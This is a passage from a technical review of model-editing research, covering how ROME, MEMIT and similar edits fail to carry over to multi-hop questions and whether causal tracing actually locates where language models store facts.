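The old answer is the least common failure after in-context editing and ROME, although we would expect it to be the most common if the edit hadn't reached the implied facts. The table understates the old answer's share, though, because the old answer is correct on questions about preservation and relation specificity, so failures there can only be of the other two kinds. It's also debatable whether "unknown" is always a failure. Someone who has just heard that Prince had a different mother might reasonably say that they no longer know who his siblings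 were.

### Questions that chain several facts

*MQUAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) focuses on chains of facts. One of its questions is which city the employer of WALL-E's creator is headquartered in. Before editing, the chain runs from WALL-E to Andrew Stanton to Pixar to Emeryville. Two edits then make James Watt the creator of WALL-E and move the University of Glasgow, Watt's employer, to Beijing, so the model should now answer "Beijing".

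The researchers took chains of two to four facts from Wikidata and kept only those in which GPT-J could recall every unedited fact on its own. ChatGPT wrote three versions of each question, and a model gets credit if it answers any of the three correctly. The main test has 3,000 of these multi-hop questions, each with up to four edits. They tested models both by asking for the answer directly and by using chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out the intermediate steps first.

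| GPT-J | Edited facts recalled | Multi-hop, direct | Multi-hop, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 46.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| MEND | 73.2 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| ROME | 88.3 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

Zhong and colleagues conclude that these methods are "hard coding" facts into the model rather than integrating them with what it knows.

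The fall from 40.5% to 7.4% somewhat overstates the damage, because the questions are harder after editing. Text about WALL-E often mentions Pixar, so the unedited model may get to "Emeryville" without following the chain. No text connects WALL-E with Beijing, so the edited model has to follow every step. Even before editing, the model answered fewer than half of the questions correctly, although it could recall every fact involved.

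The model edited by ROME also did worse on longer chains. With chain-of-thought prompting, it answered 37.3% of the two-step questions correctly, close to the unedited model's 39.5%. Its accuracy was only 10.0% on three-step questions and 7.7% on four-step questions, compared with 31.1% and 52.4% for the unedited model. Longer chains can also contain more edits, and accuracy was much lower with three or four edits than with one or two. "Hard coding" is therefore a better description of ROME's results on long chains, or when the model must answer at once, than on short chains that the model can write out.

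Zhong and colleagues also built MeLLo, a form of in-context editing for chains of facts. It stores the edited facts as sentences outside the model and has the model split each question into steps. At each step, it retrieves the most similar stored sentence and prompts the model to check whether that sentence contradicts the model's own answer. GPT-J answered 38.9% of the questions correctly this way, about as many as before any edits. When the edits for all 3,000 questions were stored together, accuracy fell to 14.2%, in part because retrieval often missed a relevant sentence.

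### Writing out the steps

Newer models usually write out steps without special prompting. In *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) edited several of these models with ROME and MEMIT and asked them multi-hop questions in an ordinary chat format. Another language model scored how well each answer agreed with the new facts, and the scores were converted to a 100-point scale. After ROME edits, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 55.0, Mistral 7B 64.6 and Qwen3.5 9B 65.8. Without edits, Llama scored 3.4 and Mistral 5.0. Most of the edited Qwen model's answers received either full marks (56.7%) or none (24.2%).

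Ye and colleagues found that the edited Qwen model had reasoned step by step in 81.3% of its correct answers. Suppose someone edits a model to name a new prime minister and then asks who the prime minister's spouse is. If the model first writes the new prime minister's name, what remains is an ordinary question about that person, so the edit only has to work on the question of who the prime minister is. The good scores therefore show that the model can use the edited fact, but not that the edit changed any implied fact in the weights.

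Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, found much less carry-over in a larger model, Qwen3 32B. One of their datasets, FictBio, contains plausible changes, such as invented people becoming chief executives or government officials. They compared editing methods with ordinary fine-tuning and with distillation, which trains the model to answer as it would with a short background story about the change in its prompt. The table gives accuracy when the model had to answer without writing out its reasoning.

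| Qwen3 32B on FictBio | Edited fact, reworded | Multi-hop | Multi-hop with two or three new facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37.7 | 3.0 | 13.5 |
| MEMIT | 61.7 | 3.6 | 15.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 63.2 | 4.3 | 15.6 |
| Fine-tuning on single facts | 100 | 86.5 | 36.5 |
| Distillation on single facts | 98.2 | 88.7 | 62.5 |
| Distillation on multi-hop questions | 99.4 | 93.8 | 71.9 |

The three editing methods also did badly when the model was allowed to reason, which seems to contradict the results in chat format. The first column may explain why the two studies differ. Step-by-step reasoning helps only if the edit works in the words the model uses for the intermediate step. In Qwen3 32B, ROME's edits failed on most rewordings, whereas Ye and colleagues report success on at least 95% of paraphrases in Llama and Mistral. Gao and colleagues also wrote all the facts into the model together, which is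 difficult for a method designed to edit one fact.

The fine-tuning result matters for the argument about storage because it shows that at least some implied answers do follow when the direct fact changes. The training questions covered only the new facts themselves, yet the model then answered 86.5% of the multi-hop questions without writing out any steps. The editing methods also changed the direct answers, but with almost none of this benefit on the multi-hop questions.

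### Looking up the second fact too late

One explanation concerns the order in which a transformer computes things. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) studies two-step prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model has to get from the song to John Lennon, whom the prompt doesn't mention, and then from Lennon to Yoko Ono.

To see when each name appears, they copied hidden states into a separate prompt that leads the model to describe what each state represents. In LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, "John Lennon" or its equivalent first appeared at layer 7.7 on average, at the last token of the song's title, and the final answer at layer 16.9, at the end of the prompt. The method recovered the middle name in only about half the cases, so other routes to the answer may exist.

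If the first step finishes at layer 8, the model must retrieve Lennon's spouse in the layers after that, even if earlier layers would do it better. Biran and colleagues tested this on questions the model got wrong although it could recall both facts separately. They copied a hidden state from a later layer back into an earlier one, which gave it a second pass through the earlier layers. Depending on the model and position, this fixed between 32% and 66% of the failures. They counted a question as fixed if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has 496 such pairs, so some of the successes may be luck.

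This is a problem for ROME, which edits GPT-J at layer 5. Suppose ROME changes John Lennon's spouse to someone else. When the prompt names Lennon, the hidden state at the end of his name matches the edit's key at layer 5, and the model gives the new answer. When the prompt mentions a Lennon song without naming him, a representation of Lennon may not form until layer 8. That is after the edited layer, so the model relies on later layers that ROME didn't change.

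*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this prediction by making ROME edits at different layers of GPT-J. Some questions required the edited fact for the first step, and others for the second.

| Layers edited | Edited fact comes first | Edited fact comes second | CounterFact specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3 | 3.9 | 76.3 |
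| 10 | 22.5 | 6.7 | 69.3 |
| 15 | 14.2 | 8.9 | 65.6 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 65.6 |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 23.3 | 39.8 | 17.0 |

As predicted, single-layer edits work better in early layers for the first step and in late layers for the second. Late edits are weak even for the second step, probably because they generalize badly. After edits at layer 20, the model correctly answered only 28.1% of reworded questions about the edited fact itself. He and colleagues attribute this to the key, which changes more with the prompt's wording in later layers.

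They then copied the same fact into six layers, and accuracy on the second step rose to 39.8%, which they attribute partly to the extra routes this gives the model. But when the edited fact comes second, the correct final answer is the word the edit inserts, so a model that produced that word too readily would also get these questions right. This model's specificity of 17.0% means that it produces the word for most neighbouring subjects. When the edited fact comes first, the correct answer is a different word, and six copies did slightly worse than one. The single-layer results are therefore better evidence for the explanation than the larger improvement from copying.

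He and colleagues also found that the new word itself causes errors. After an edit at layer 5, the model gave the intermediate answer instead of the final one on 29.8% of the questions it could otherwise have answered correctly, compared with 3.2% for the unedited model.

### Facts that share weights

The other explanations concern weights that facts have in common. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, measured how similarly two facts depend on the model's weights θ. For a fact *x* with question $q_x$ and answer $a_x$, and a related fact *y*, their measure is the cosine of the angle between two gradients:

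$$\mathrm{GradSim}(x,y) = \cos\left(\nabla_\theta P(a_x \mid q_x),\ \nabla_\theta P(a_y \mid q_y)\right)$$

They compared this with how well ROME and MEMIT edits to GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B carried over to the related fact in RippleEdits, and found a correlation as high as 0.85.

Some correlation follows from calculus. If an edit moves the weights a small distance η along the gradient for *x*, the probability of the answer to *y* changes by approximately

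$$\Delta P(a_y \mid q_y) \approx \eta\, \nabla_\theta P(a_x \mid q_x) \cdot \nabla_\theta P(a_y \mid q_y)$$

which is large when the gradients point the same way. ROME and MEMIT make bigger, more targeted changes than this, so the result wasn't guaranteed. It still gives only a partial explanation, because it leaves open why some related facts have similar gradients and others don't. Qin and colleagues themselves say that they haven't shown a causal link.

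The failures they describe suggest that gradient similarity has little to do with logic. After an edit made Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, the models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients for a statement and its negation were very similar. When asked what language DiCaprio speaks, the models tended to answer "Syria", and the edited fact's gradient was more similar to the gradient for that wrong answer than to the one for "Arabic". In a bilingual model, gradients for the same fact in English and Chinese had almost no similarity, and edits in one language rarely carried over to the other.

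Sharing can also mean that an edit damages related facts instead of updating them. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer on facts about 2,048 artificial entities arranged in three different circular orders. The facts recorded which entity came one to four places before or after another. Before editing, the model's hidden states formed rings that matched these orders, and the model could infer relations not stated directly in its training text.

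The facts in such a ring constrain each other. If someone changes which entity comes after number 5, many other facts should change as well. A ROME edit that moved an answer by one place lowered accuracy on facts from another of the circular orders by 1.9 percentage points. Moving it by two places lowered accuracy by 66.7 points. To measure what happened to the rings, the researchers computed the distances between all pairs of entities in the hidden states before editing ($D_\varnothing$) and afterwards ($D_*$):

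$$R = \frac{\|D_* - D_\varnothing\|_F}{\|D_\varnothing\|_F}$$

The subscript *F* means the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A value of 0 means no distance changed. The larger the change, the more accuracy the model lost.

Nishi and colleagues saw a milder version of this in Llama 3 8B, whose hidden states for the months form a ring. They used MEMIT to make 36 false edits about the order of the months. The further the false answers were from the true ones, the more distorted the ring became and the worse the model did on a general reasoning test. One edit in a tiny model and 36 contradictory edits in Llama are both extreme cases, so the experiments are better evidence of how such damage can happen than of how often a normal edit causes it.

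### Which facts ought to change

All of these tests assume that we know the right answers after an edit. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue that we often don't. They point out that model editing is a version of belief revision, the problem of how a rational person should adjust their beliefs to new information, and that philosophers haven't agreed on a solution.

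If we tell a model that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are from the same country, they could both be American, both Canadian or both something else. Even simpler edits can be ambiguous. One of the paper's examples is "The Space Needle is in London". Someone might have moved the tower, it might always have been there, or London might be a place near Seattle. Each has different consequences for the tower's architect, its history and Seattle's skyline. A person who heard the claim in conversation could use the source and context to choose between these possibilities or reject the claim, but an editing method gets only a prompt and a new answer.

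The right response also depends on what else the model believes, and two rational people with different background beliefs can draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Hase and colleagues add that a language model may not have a single set of beliefs to revise, because it learned to imitate many authors.

This objection is weaker against tests of facts that follow directly from the edit. If Carminowe is Prince's sibling, then Prince must be Carminowe's sibling. If the Space Needle is in Paris, it is in France on any ordinary understanding, though its architect is uncertain. The objection is strongest where a benchmark expects a specific answer to a question the edit leaves open. For example, one edit makes James Watt, who died in 1819, the creator of WALL-E, and it's hard to say what else would be true if he were.

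Ye and colleagues make the related mathematical point that an edit specifies the answer to one prompt, but countless settings of the weights produce that answer and can give different answers to other prompts. The details of the method determine which setting results. For example, MEMIT usually searches for its new value with a learning rate of 0.5, which produces hidden states of abnormal length. Lowering the rate to 0.01 made the model less likely to repeat the new answer where it didn't belong, and helped more than an earlier set of constraints meant for the same purpose.

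To get a test with definite answers, Hase and colleagues trained a small model of 83 million parameters on an invented world in which, for instance, people's schools influence their occupations. They calculated what an ideal Bayesian reasoner would believe after each edit. They edited the model with a form of fine-tuning that makes rank-one changes to the second matrices of the MLP layers. The edited fact was always correct, but when the edit should have changed a second fact about the same person, the model's output matched the ideal reasoner's belief only 1% of the time.

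Even here, the ideal answer depends on a modelling choice. The ideal reasoner infers a person's occupation only from their school, although the training text also stated occupations directly. A reader who had seen many sentences calling someone a Hollywood producer might sensibly still believe it after learning that the person attended a different university.

### A missed fact or a separate one

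A failed ripple test can be explained in two ways. The edit may have missed the stored fact and only changed the answers to direct questions, leaving the old fact available elsewhere in the network. Or the edit may have replaced the stored fact, but the model stores the implied facts separately, so even a perfect local edit would not change them.

The small model from the invented world fits the second reading well. It had learned each person's occupation from sentences that stated it, so it didn't have to infer the occupation from the school, and changing the school had no effect. Something similar may explain why logical generalization was so poor for popular subjects in RippleEdits. Text about famous people is more likely to state facts that a reader could have inferred, and a model trained on that text can learn each fact separately.

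But separate storage can't explain why ROME's edits did so much harm to other facts about the same subject. If the model stored those facts separately and the edit changed only one of them, the others should have survived. Some evidence also suggests that the old fact remains after an edit. He et al. found the original answer among the model's ten most likely tokens in 46% of cases after a ROME edit. This is weak evidence at best, since an old answer such as "Seattle" would be a plausible guess for any question about a city.

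If implied facts are separate from the edited fact, a failed ripple test isn't evidence against the edited fact being in layer 5. The two-step experiments are harder to reconcile with a fact having a single location. A model seems to look up Lennon's spouse in early layers when the prompt names Lennon, and in later layers when it first has to work out who performed the song. If so, the fact must be available at both depths, and an edit to one layer would miss some of its uses even if that layer stored the fact.

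## Whether edits succeed where tracing locates the fact

ROME and MEMIT edit the layers that causal tracing picks out. The usual argument for this choice has two premises:

1. Causal tracing finds the layers where a model stores a given fact.
2. An edit works by overwriting what the model has stored.

If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, and edits work best where the fact is stored, then an edit to the Space Needle's location should work best in the layers where tracing finds that fact, even if the model stores other facts elsewhere. Meng and colleagues couldn't check this because they averaged their tracing and editing results over many facts before comparing them. Hase and colleagues compared tracing and editing results for each fact separately.

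### The test on 652 facts

The experiment started with about a tenth of CounterFact and kept only the facts that GPT-J could complete, so that there would be a stored fact to locate. A fact counted as completed if the right answer appeared in the first 36 tokens the model generated. This was true of 32.6% of the sample, which left 652 facts.

For each fact, they restored MLP outputs in windows of five layers. At every layer *l*, they took the largest indirect effect at any token position *i* and divided it by the total effect:

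$$T_l = \max_i \frac{\mathrm{IE}_{i,l}}{\mathrm{TE}}$$

A value of 0 means that restoring the window did nothing, and 1 means that it brought back the correct answer's full probability.

They then used ROME to write a false answer into layers 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28, one layer at a time. (They count layers from 1, so their layer 6 is the one that Meng and colleagues call layer 5.) The score for an edit is the share of the possible gain in probability that it achieved:

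$$S = \frac{P_{\text{after}}[o^*] - P_{\text{before}}[o^*]}{1 - P_{\text{before}}[o^*]}$$

If the false answer rises from 2% to 51%, the edit has gained 49 of a possible 98 points and scores 0.5.

If the two premises hold, facts with a large tracing effect at layer 6 should be easier to edit there. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success at that layer was −0.13, which is weak and in the opposite direction from the prediction, and at most other layers it was close to zero. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last, even though tracing placed many of the facts far from layer 6.

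Hase and colleagues also fitted regressions that predict an edit's score from the layer, the tracing effect or both. The version with both gives each layer its own average $a_l$ and its own slope $b_l$:

$$S_{f,l} = a_l + b_l\,T_{f,l} + \text{error}$$

where *f* stands for the fact. The layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in scores, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%, so tracing added 0.1 percentage points.

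The 94.7% probably reflects little more than the failure of layer 28, not a large difference between editing layer 6 and editing layer 17. If eight layers scored about 0.98 and the last scored about 0, the standard deviation of all the scores would be 0.31. The regression on tracing alone explains almost nothing, so its typical error would be close to 0.31 in this case, and it is 0.315. More importantly, ROME succeeded at nearly every layer, wherever tracing had placed the fact.

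### Making the edit more like tracing

Tracing starts from a noisy input and recovers the correct answer, whereas ROME starts from a clean input and inserts a wrong one. This difference alone might explain why the results disagree, so Hase and colleagues designed four other editing tasks, some closer to tracing. In one of their examples, the standard edit changes the location of the Autonomous University of Madrid from Spain to Sweden.

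The table gives the percentage of variance that the layer explains and the percentage points that tracing adds. Fine-tuning here means constrained fine-tuning of five adjacent layers, the same number restored in tracing.

| Task | What the edit does | ROME: layer | ROME: tracing adds | Fine-tuning: layer | Fine-tuning: tracing adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard edit | Makes "Sweden" likely | 94.7 | 0.1 | 77.5 | 0.2 |
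| Tracing Reversal | Makes the model give the answer it gives when the subject is noisy | 29.4 | 1.5 | 75.1 | 0.1 |
| Fact Erasure | Makes "Spain" unlikely | 85.7 | 0.0 | 69.8 | 0.2 |
| Fact Amplification | Makes "Spain" more likely | 88.0 | 0.0 | 42.4 | 1.1 |
| Fact Forcing | Makes "Spain" likely even though the subject is noisy | 42.2 | 0.3 | 63.4 | 3.2 |

Fact Erasure is the editing task most relevant to storage, because the layers that hold "Spain" ought to be the best place to remove it. Tracing did not help find the best layers for erasure. But an edit can make "Spain" unlikely without removing anything, by adding a vector that lowers its probability. Many layers may be able to do that, just as many can raise the probability of "Sweden".

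Tracing predicted edit success best in Fact Forcing, the task most like tracing, with the same noisy input and the same goal. The noisy input seems to be the reason, since changing the target answer or the direction of the edit made little difference in the other tasks. Tracing effects may therefore reflect which layers can repair a noisy input, which isn't the same as which layers store the fact. Even in Fact Forcing, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

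Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with GPT-2 XL, with questions from zsRE, with a tracing window of ten layers, and with effects measured only at the last subject token. They also located facts a different way, by setting MLP outputs at the subject tokens to zero and measuring how much the answer's probability fell. None of these changes made a fact's location a useful guide to where an edit would work.

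### Whether the test could have found a connection

One reason for doubt is that if nearly every edit at layer 6 succeeds, success rates hardly differ between facts, so there is little variation for tracing to predict. The researchers had tuned the methods to score no higher than 99%, but that is still very close to the maximum.

Paraphrases give a better test, because the layer explained only 27.9% of the variance in ROME's paraphrase scores. Tracing added 2.4 points, which is more than 0.1, but most of the variance was still unexplained, so the ceiling can't be the whole reason for the weak result. The gain also doesn't mean that edits generalize better where tracing finds the fact, since the regression counts negative relationships too. When Hase and colleagues averaged the scores for the edited prompt, paraphrases and neighbouring subjects, the relationship with tracing was somewhat negative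 at most layers.

Facts may be so spread out that an edit at any layer affects part of them. To test this, the researchers selected 74 facts with concentrated effects, meaning that at most three layers other than the peak had at least half the peak's effect. Tracing added only 0.2 points for these facts.

Tracing may instead measure a real location badly, which is harder to rule out. The peak depends partly on the window. With a window of ten, restoring "layer 1" restores only layers 1 to 5, while restoring "layer 5" restores layers 1 to 10, which gives layer 5 an advantage unrelated to the fact. Benz and colleagues also found that the peak for one fact moved by several layers when they reworded the prompt. A measure this unstable would predict edit success poorly even if each fact had its own layer. In that case the first premise would be wrong, but the second could still be true.

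Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, avoided tracing's errors by trying every layer for every edit. They used the corrected version of ROME in three models and compared the best layer for each edit with the best single layer for the whole dataset. On CounterFact, success rates were again near the ceiling, with GPT-2 XL averaging 100% with the best layer for each edit and 98.7% with one fixed layer. WikiBio is a harder dataset, which leaves more room for a difference between the two.

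| Success on WikiBio | Best layer for each edit | Best single layer | Layer chosen by tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 89.0 | 82.6 | 68.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 93.0 | 85.4 | 68.2 |

Picking the best of many layers after seeing the results inflates the scores in the first column and, to a lesser extent, the second. Choosing a layer for each fact may therefore help, but by at most 6 to 8 points here. The traced layer did much worse than the layers in either column. Datta and colleagues also found that the best single layer differed between models but was largely the same for different facts in one model, which suggests that it depends more on the network than on where the network stores a particular fact.

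### Why the averages agree

Meng and colleagues found that the effects measured by causal tracing and the success of edits both peaked, on average, in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL. The two averages can peak in the same layers even if tracing an individual fact doesn't help predict which layer to edit, as these invented figures show.

| | Tracing effect, layer 5 | Tracing effect, layer 17 | Edit success, layer 5 | Edit success, layer 17 |
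|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 99% | 97% |
| Fact B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 99% | 97% |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 99% | 97% |

Editing layer 5 works better than editing layer 17 even for fact B, which tracing locates in layer 17. Edit success here depends on something that affects all facts alike, such as how early or late in the network an edit can still take effect. The two methods seem to confirm each other when results are averaged across facts, because layer 5 has both the larger average tracing effect and the better edits on average.

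Even the layer that works best on average depends on how one scores the edit. To test for unwanted changes to the subject, Hase and colleagues had GPT-J write short descriptions of each subject before the edit, then measured how much the edit raised the descriptions' perplexity. Later layers generally did better on this test, although they mostly did worse on the other scores. Including the test in the overall score shrank the differences between layers and moved the best ones towards the middle.

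The choice of token is better evidence for tracing. Hase and colleagues accept that tracing helped reveal the role of the last subject token, and that ROME works better there on average. They add that a fact-by-fact comparison would be stronger evidence here too. The last subject token is also the first position where a left-to-right model has processed the whole name, which would favour edits there regardless of where the fact was stored.

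Models that attend in both directions help to separate these explanations. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* reports that edits to two such models, LLaDA and Dream, worked best at the last subject token, remained strong at the first subject token and were much weaker at tokens after the name. In these models, the first token's state can include information from the rest of the name. The result therefore fits the idea that an edit has to be made at a token whose state identifies the subject, whether or not the model stores the fact there.

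### Which premise to give up

Meng and colleagues might reply with their conjecture that any middle MLP layer could store a fact. If so, a new fact doesn't have to go where the old one was, and edits should work across the middle layers regardless of the tracing results. This would explain much of the result, though not why ROME also scored above 96% at layers 1 and 25 of a 28-layer model. But if a new fact can be stored somewhere else, a successful edit is no longer evidence of where the old one was.

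Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing shows where the model's internal states carry information during a run, while editing shows where best to intervene to change the answer. If so, both sets of results can be correct, but a successful edit can't confirm what tracing found.

This conclusion is more careful than some of the paper's other statements, which describe facts as "stored" in the layers where tracing finds them. Tracing can't establish that they are stored there. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (Nief, Reber et al., 2025) points out that replacing an internal state also replaces everything that earlier layers wrote into it, so tracing can't show whether a component looked something up or only passed it on. The experiment therefore shows that the two premises can't both hold as stated, but not which one is false.

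### The best edit at a random place

Wang and Veitch compared how edits at chosen and random locations in Alpaca-7B changed the truthfulness of its answers. They trained a simple classifier on the output of each of the model's 1,024 attention heads to tell true answers from false ones, and chose the 16 heads whose classifiers were most accurate.

They first used a standard edit, which adds the average difference between a head's outputs on true and false answers. The 16 chosen heads did far better than random sets of 16 (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), so the location looked right. They then used training to search for the best edit at each set of heads. The best edit at the chosen heads worked about as well as training the whole model to be truthful, but edits at random heads often worked just as well. When they edited 24 random heads one at a time, five were as effective, and none of those five had high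 classifier accuracy.

Wang and Veitch suggest that the first comparison was misleading because the same statistics determined both the choice of heads and the edit. If a head's outputs on true and false answers are hard to tell apart, their average difference makes a poor edit, even if a better edit exists at that head. Dai and colleagues' comparison with random neurons has a similar weakness, because they applied the same fixed edit to both groups and never looked for the best edit to the random neurons.

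Truthfulness is a general behaviour, so these results don't prove that editing a random MLP layer would work as well for a particular fact. But ROME also searches for an effective value at whatever layer the researcher chooses, and its success across GPT-J's layers suggests that a random layer might work as well.

### Cases where location made a difference

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) replies to Hase and colleagues that some ways of locating facts are better than others. Causal tracing ranks components by their effect on the final answer, and Guo and colleagues suspect that this favours components that turn information into an answer over those that supply it. They instead looked for the MLP layers that add facts about the subject to the residual stream, a stage they call fact lookup.

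One of their datasets pairs 1,567 athletes with their sports. To find the lookup layers, they trained classifiers to read an athlete's sport from the model's internal states and chose the layers over which accuracy rose fastest. They then fine-tuned only those layers to give 16 or 64 athletes the wrong sport, and compared the results with those from fine-tuning components chosen by tracing, components chosen at random, or the whole model. They ran the experiment on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

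The lookup edits carried over better to multiple-choice questions, beating the other methods by more than 40%. The researchers also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten information came back after edits to traced components, compared with about 20% after lookup edits. Edits to traced components were often no better than fine-tuning the whole model, which supports Hase and colleagues' doubts about tracing.

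This is better evidence for a location than ROME's success, because Guo and colleagues kept the editing method the same and changed only where they edited. The multiple-choice result can still be explained without storage, because a change made early enough can reach every later route to the answer, wherever the old fact came from. The retraining result is harder to explain that way, but it comes from a single task. In the other tasks, the old answers came back too easily or hardly at all, whichever components the researchers edited. When they changed all the players of one sport to golf, most locations also did about equally well on the other tests.

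In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) instead put the knowledge in a known place. They trained models on questions about invented authors, and taught 10% of the material by changing only a random tenth of the vectors $v_i$ that MLP neurons add to the residual stream. They then tried to make the models forget that material by changing either the same vectors or a random set of the same size elsewhere.

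Knowing where the target material was stored gave no clear advantage. Across two models and four unlearning methods, the researchers found no significant difference in how well the model forgot that material while keeping the rest (every p-value was above 0.3). They knew the location was correct because they had confined the training to vectors they had chosen. However, ordinary training may store knowledge differently.

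Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion about location in *LACUNA*. They planted the personal details of invented people in OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They divided the people into six groups and let each group's details change only its own random 5% of the eligible weights. They then measured whether unlearning methods changed the right weights, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method, SimNPO, scored 0.515, but it suppressed the addresses almost as well as an "oracle" method that could change only the correct weights.

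The difference appeared when they tried to recover the forgotten addresses by fine-tuning the models on other people's details and asking for the addresses up to 200 times. The oracle's model leaked the fewest, while AlphaEdit's leaked many. For numerical details such as phone numbers, though, SimNPO's model was as resistant as the oracle's.

A model can stop giving an answer without much change to the weights that held it. Changing the right weights may make the forgetting last, but this is still uncertain because Boglioni and colleagues didn't report results from applying the oracle's training method to an equally large set of wrong weights. Lee and colleagues had that control and measured forgetting, but they didn't then try to bring the knowledge back. An experiment that used the control and also tried to restore the knowledge would be a much better test of whether location matters than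 another comparison of edit success.

Some recent unlearning studies also report benefits from targeting selected layers. *QR-Erase* (2026) reports a better balance between forgetting and general performance when it removes information only from selected layers. In one test, accuracy on arithmetic fell from 81.3% to 20.3% while accuracy on a separate mathematics benchmark hardly changed. But arithmetic is a skill, and a model may store skills and individual facts differently. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) finds that selected MLP layers matter for making image-and-text models forget particular people. It uses tracing alongside tests that move weights between models, because a layer's involvement in an answer doesn't establish that its weights store the information.

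### How researchers choose layers now

Many researchers still use tracing, but usually to choose one range of layers for a whole model. *ZeroUnlearn* (2026) averages the effects over 1,000 prompts. *KUDA* (2026) runs tracing once per model and reuses the result for every dataset, because repeating it would take too much computation. *Moir* (2026) selects the run of neighbouring layers with the largest total effect, which is layers 2 to 8 in Llama 3.1 8B. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) uses tracing to choose layers for each kind of statement, though not for each fact. It edits earlier layers for a rule's formula and its description in words, and middle layers for individual instances of the rule.

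Other studies don't run tracing before editing. *CounterMoral* (Ripa and Davies, 2026) uses ROME to change moral judgments by editing the layer that a software library sets by default, and Boglioni and colleagues took their layers for AlphaEdit from earlier work. These layer choices often come from averaged tracing results, but reusing them isn't new evidence that tracing found the right place.

A more direct approach is to try the edits and see where they work. The study of LLaDA and Dream did this because the best layers for editing overlapped with the traced ones but didn't match them exactly. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) first traced Gemma 2 2B, then tested eight ranges of layers on the same 1,000 CounterFact edits before using layers 3 to 10.

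Researchers have also proposed several replacements for tracing. Datta and colleagues use gradients to estimate which layer will work best across a dataset. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) edits the layer whose neurons respond most strongly to the new fact, along with the layers on either side. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) chooses the site from the weights alone and cites Hase and colleagues as a reason not to rely on tracing.

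It isn't clear how much the choice of which layers to edit matters. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares three options in Gemma 3. On one measure of generalization, editing the last three layers scored 70.9, editing traced layers scored 75.0, and choosing layers separately for each input scored 76.3. On another, editing traced layers scored highest, at 93.3, and choosing layers for each input scored lowest, at 91.1.

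## Whether an edit rewrites knowledge or changes a word association

If ROME can make GPT-J say that a Spanish university is in Sweden by editing almost any layer, the edit may only make the model more likely to produce "Sweden" after certain words, rather than replace a stored fact. Niu and colleagues similarly argue that MLP layers contain patterns in how words go together, and that neither the neurons Dai and colleagues identified nor ROME's edits are evidence of knowledge. To test this, they applied both methods to grammar and checked whether ROME's edits carry over to reversed statements and synonyms.

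### Knowledge neurons for grammar

BERT has learned that "those horses" is correct English and "that horses" is not, but this grammatical rule isn't a fact about any subject. Niu and colleagues took 1,000 sentence pairs from BLiMP, a dataset in which the two sentences of each pair differ by a single grammatical error. One pair contains "Carl cures those horses" and the incorrect "Carl cures that horses". They treated "those" as the answer and looked for its knowledge neurons in BERT with Dai and colleagues' method. They repeated the search for 283 determiner-noun combinations, each placed in 1,000 different sentences.

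One neuron in layer 9 appeared for every combination with "these" or "those" and for none with "this" or "that". Another, in layer 10, appeared for 93% of the combinations with "this", 75% of the ones with "that" and none of the plural ones.

Setting the plural neuron to zero made plural words less likely and most singular words more likely, including words not used in the search, such as "two", "several" and "every". It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which can go with a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but occurs more often with plurals. The researchers therefore conclude in their poster that these neurons reflect which words tend to occur together, not grammatical number. That seems a little too strong, because the probabilities of words like "scattered" generally changed less than those of strictly singular or plural words. A model that learned grammar from text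 might well have a neuron that responds mainly to number and partly to words that go with it.

Changing these neurons rarely changed which determiner BERT ranked higher. The probability of "this" roughly quadrupled and that of "those" fell by more than half, but the correct determiner was still more probable in 94.8% of cases, down from 100%. In three other tests of agreement, accuracy fell by 2.0 to 2.7 percentage points.

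Dai and colleagues inferred that a few neurons store a fact because those neurons influence the answer. The grammar experiment is a useful control for this inference because a few neurons have the same kind of influence in it, with no fact triple for them to store. Influence on an answer is therefore not enough to identify stored knowledge. The neurons found for capitals may still store something about capitals, though. The method finds neurons that raise the probability of a word, and both rules and facts can raise it.

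Niu and colleagues go further and suggest that the same mechanism handles both. To compare them, they measured how similar the attribution scores are across *n* prompts. They scaled each prompt's scores to a vector of length one, put the vectors side by side in a matrix and took its largest singular value, σ₁:

$$R^2 = \frac{\sigma_1^2 - 1}{n - 1}$$

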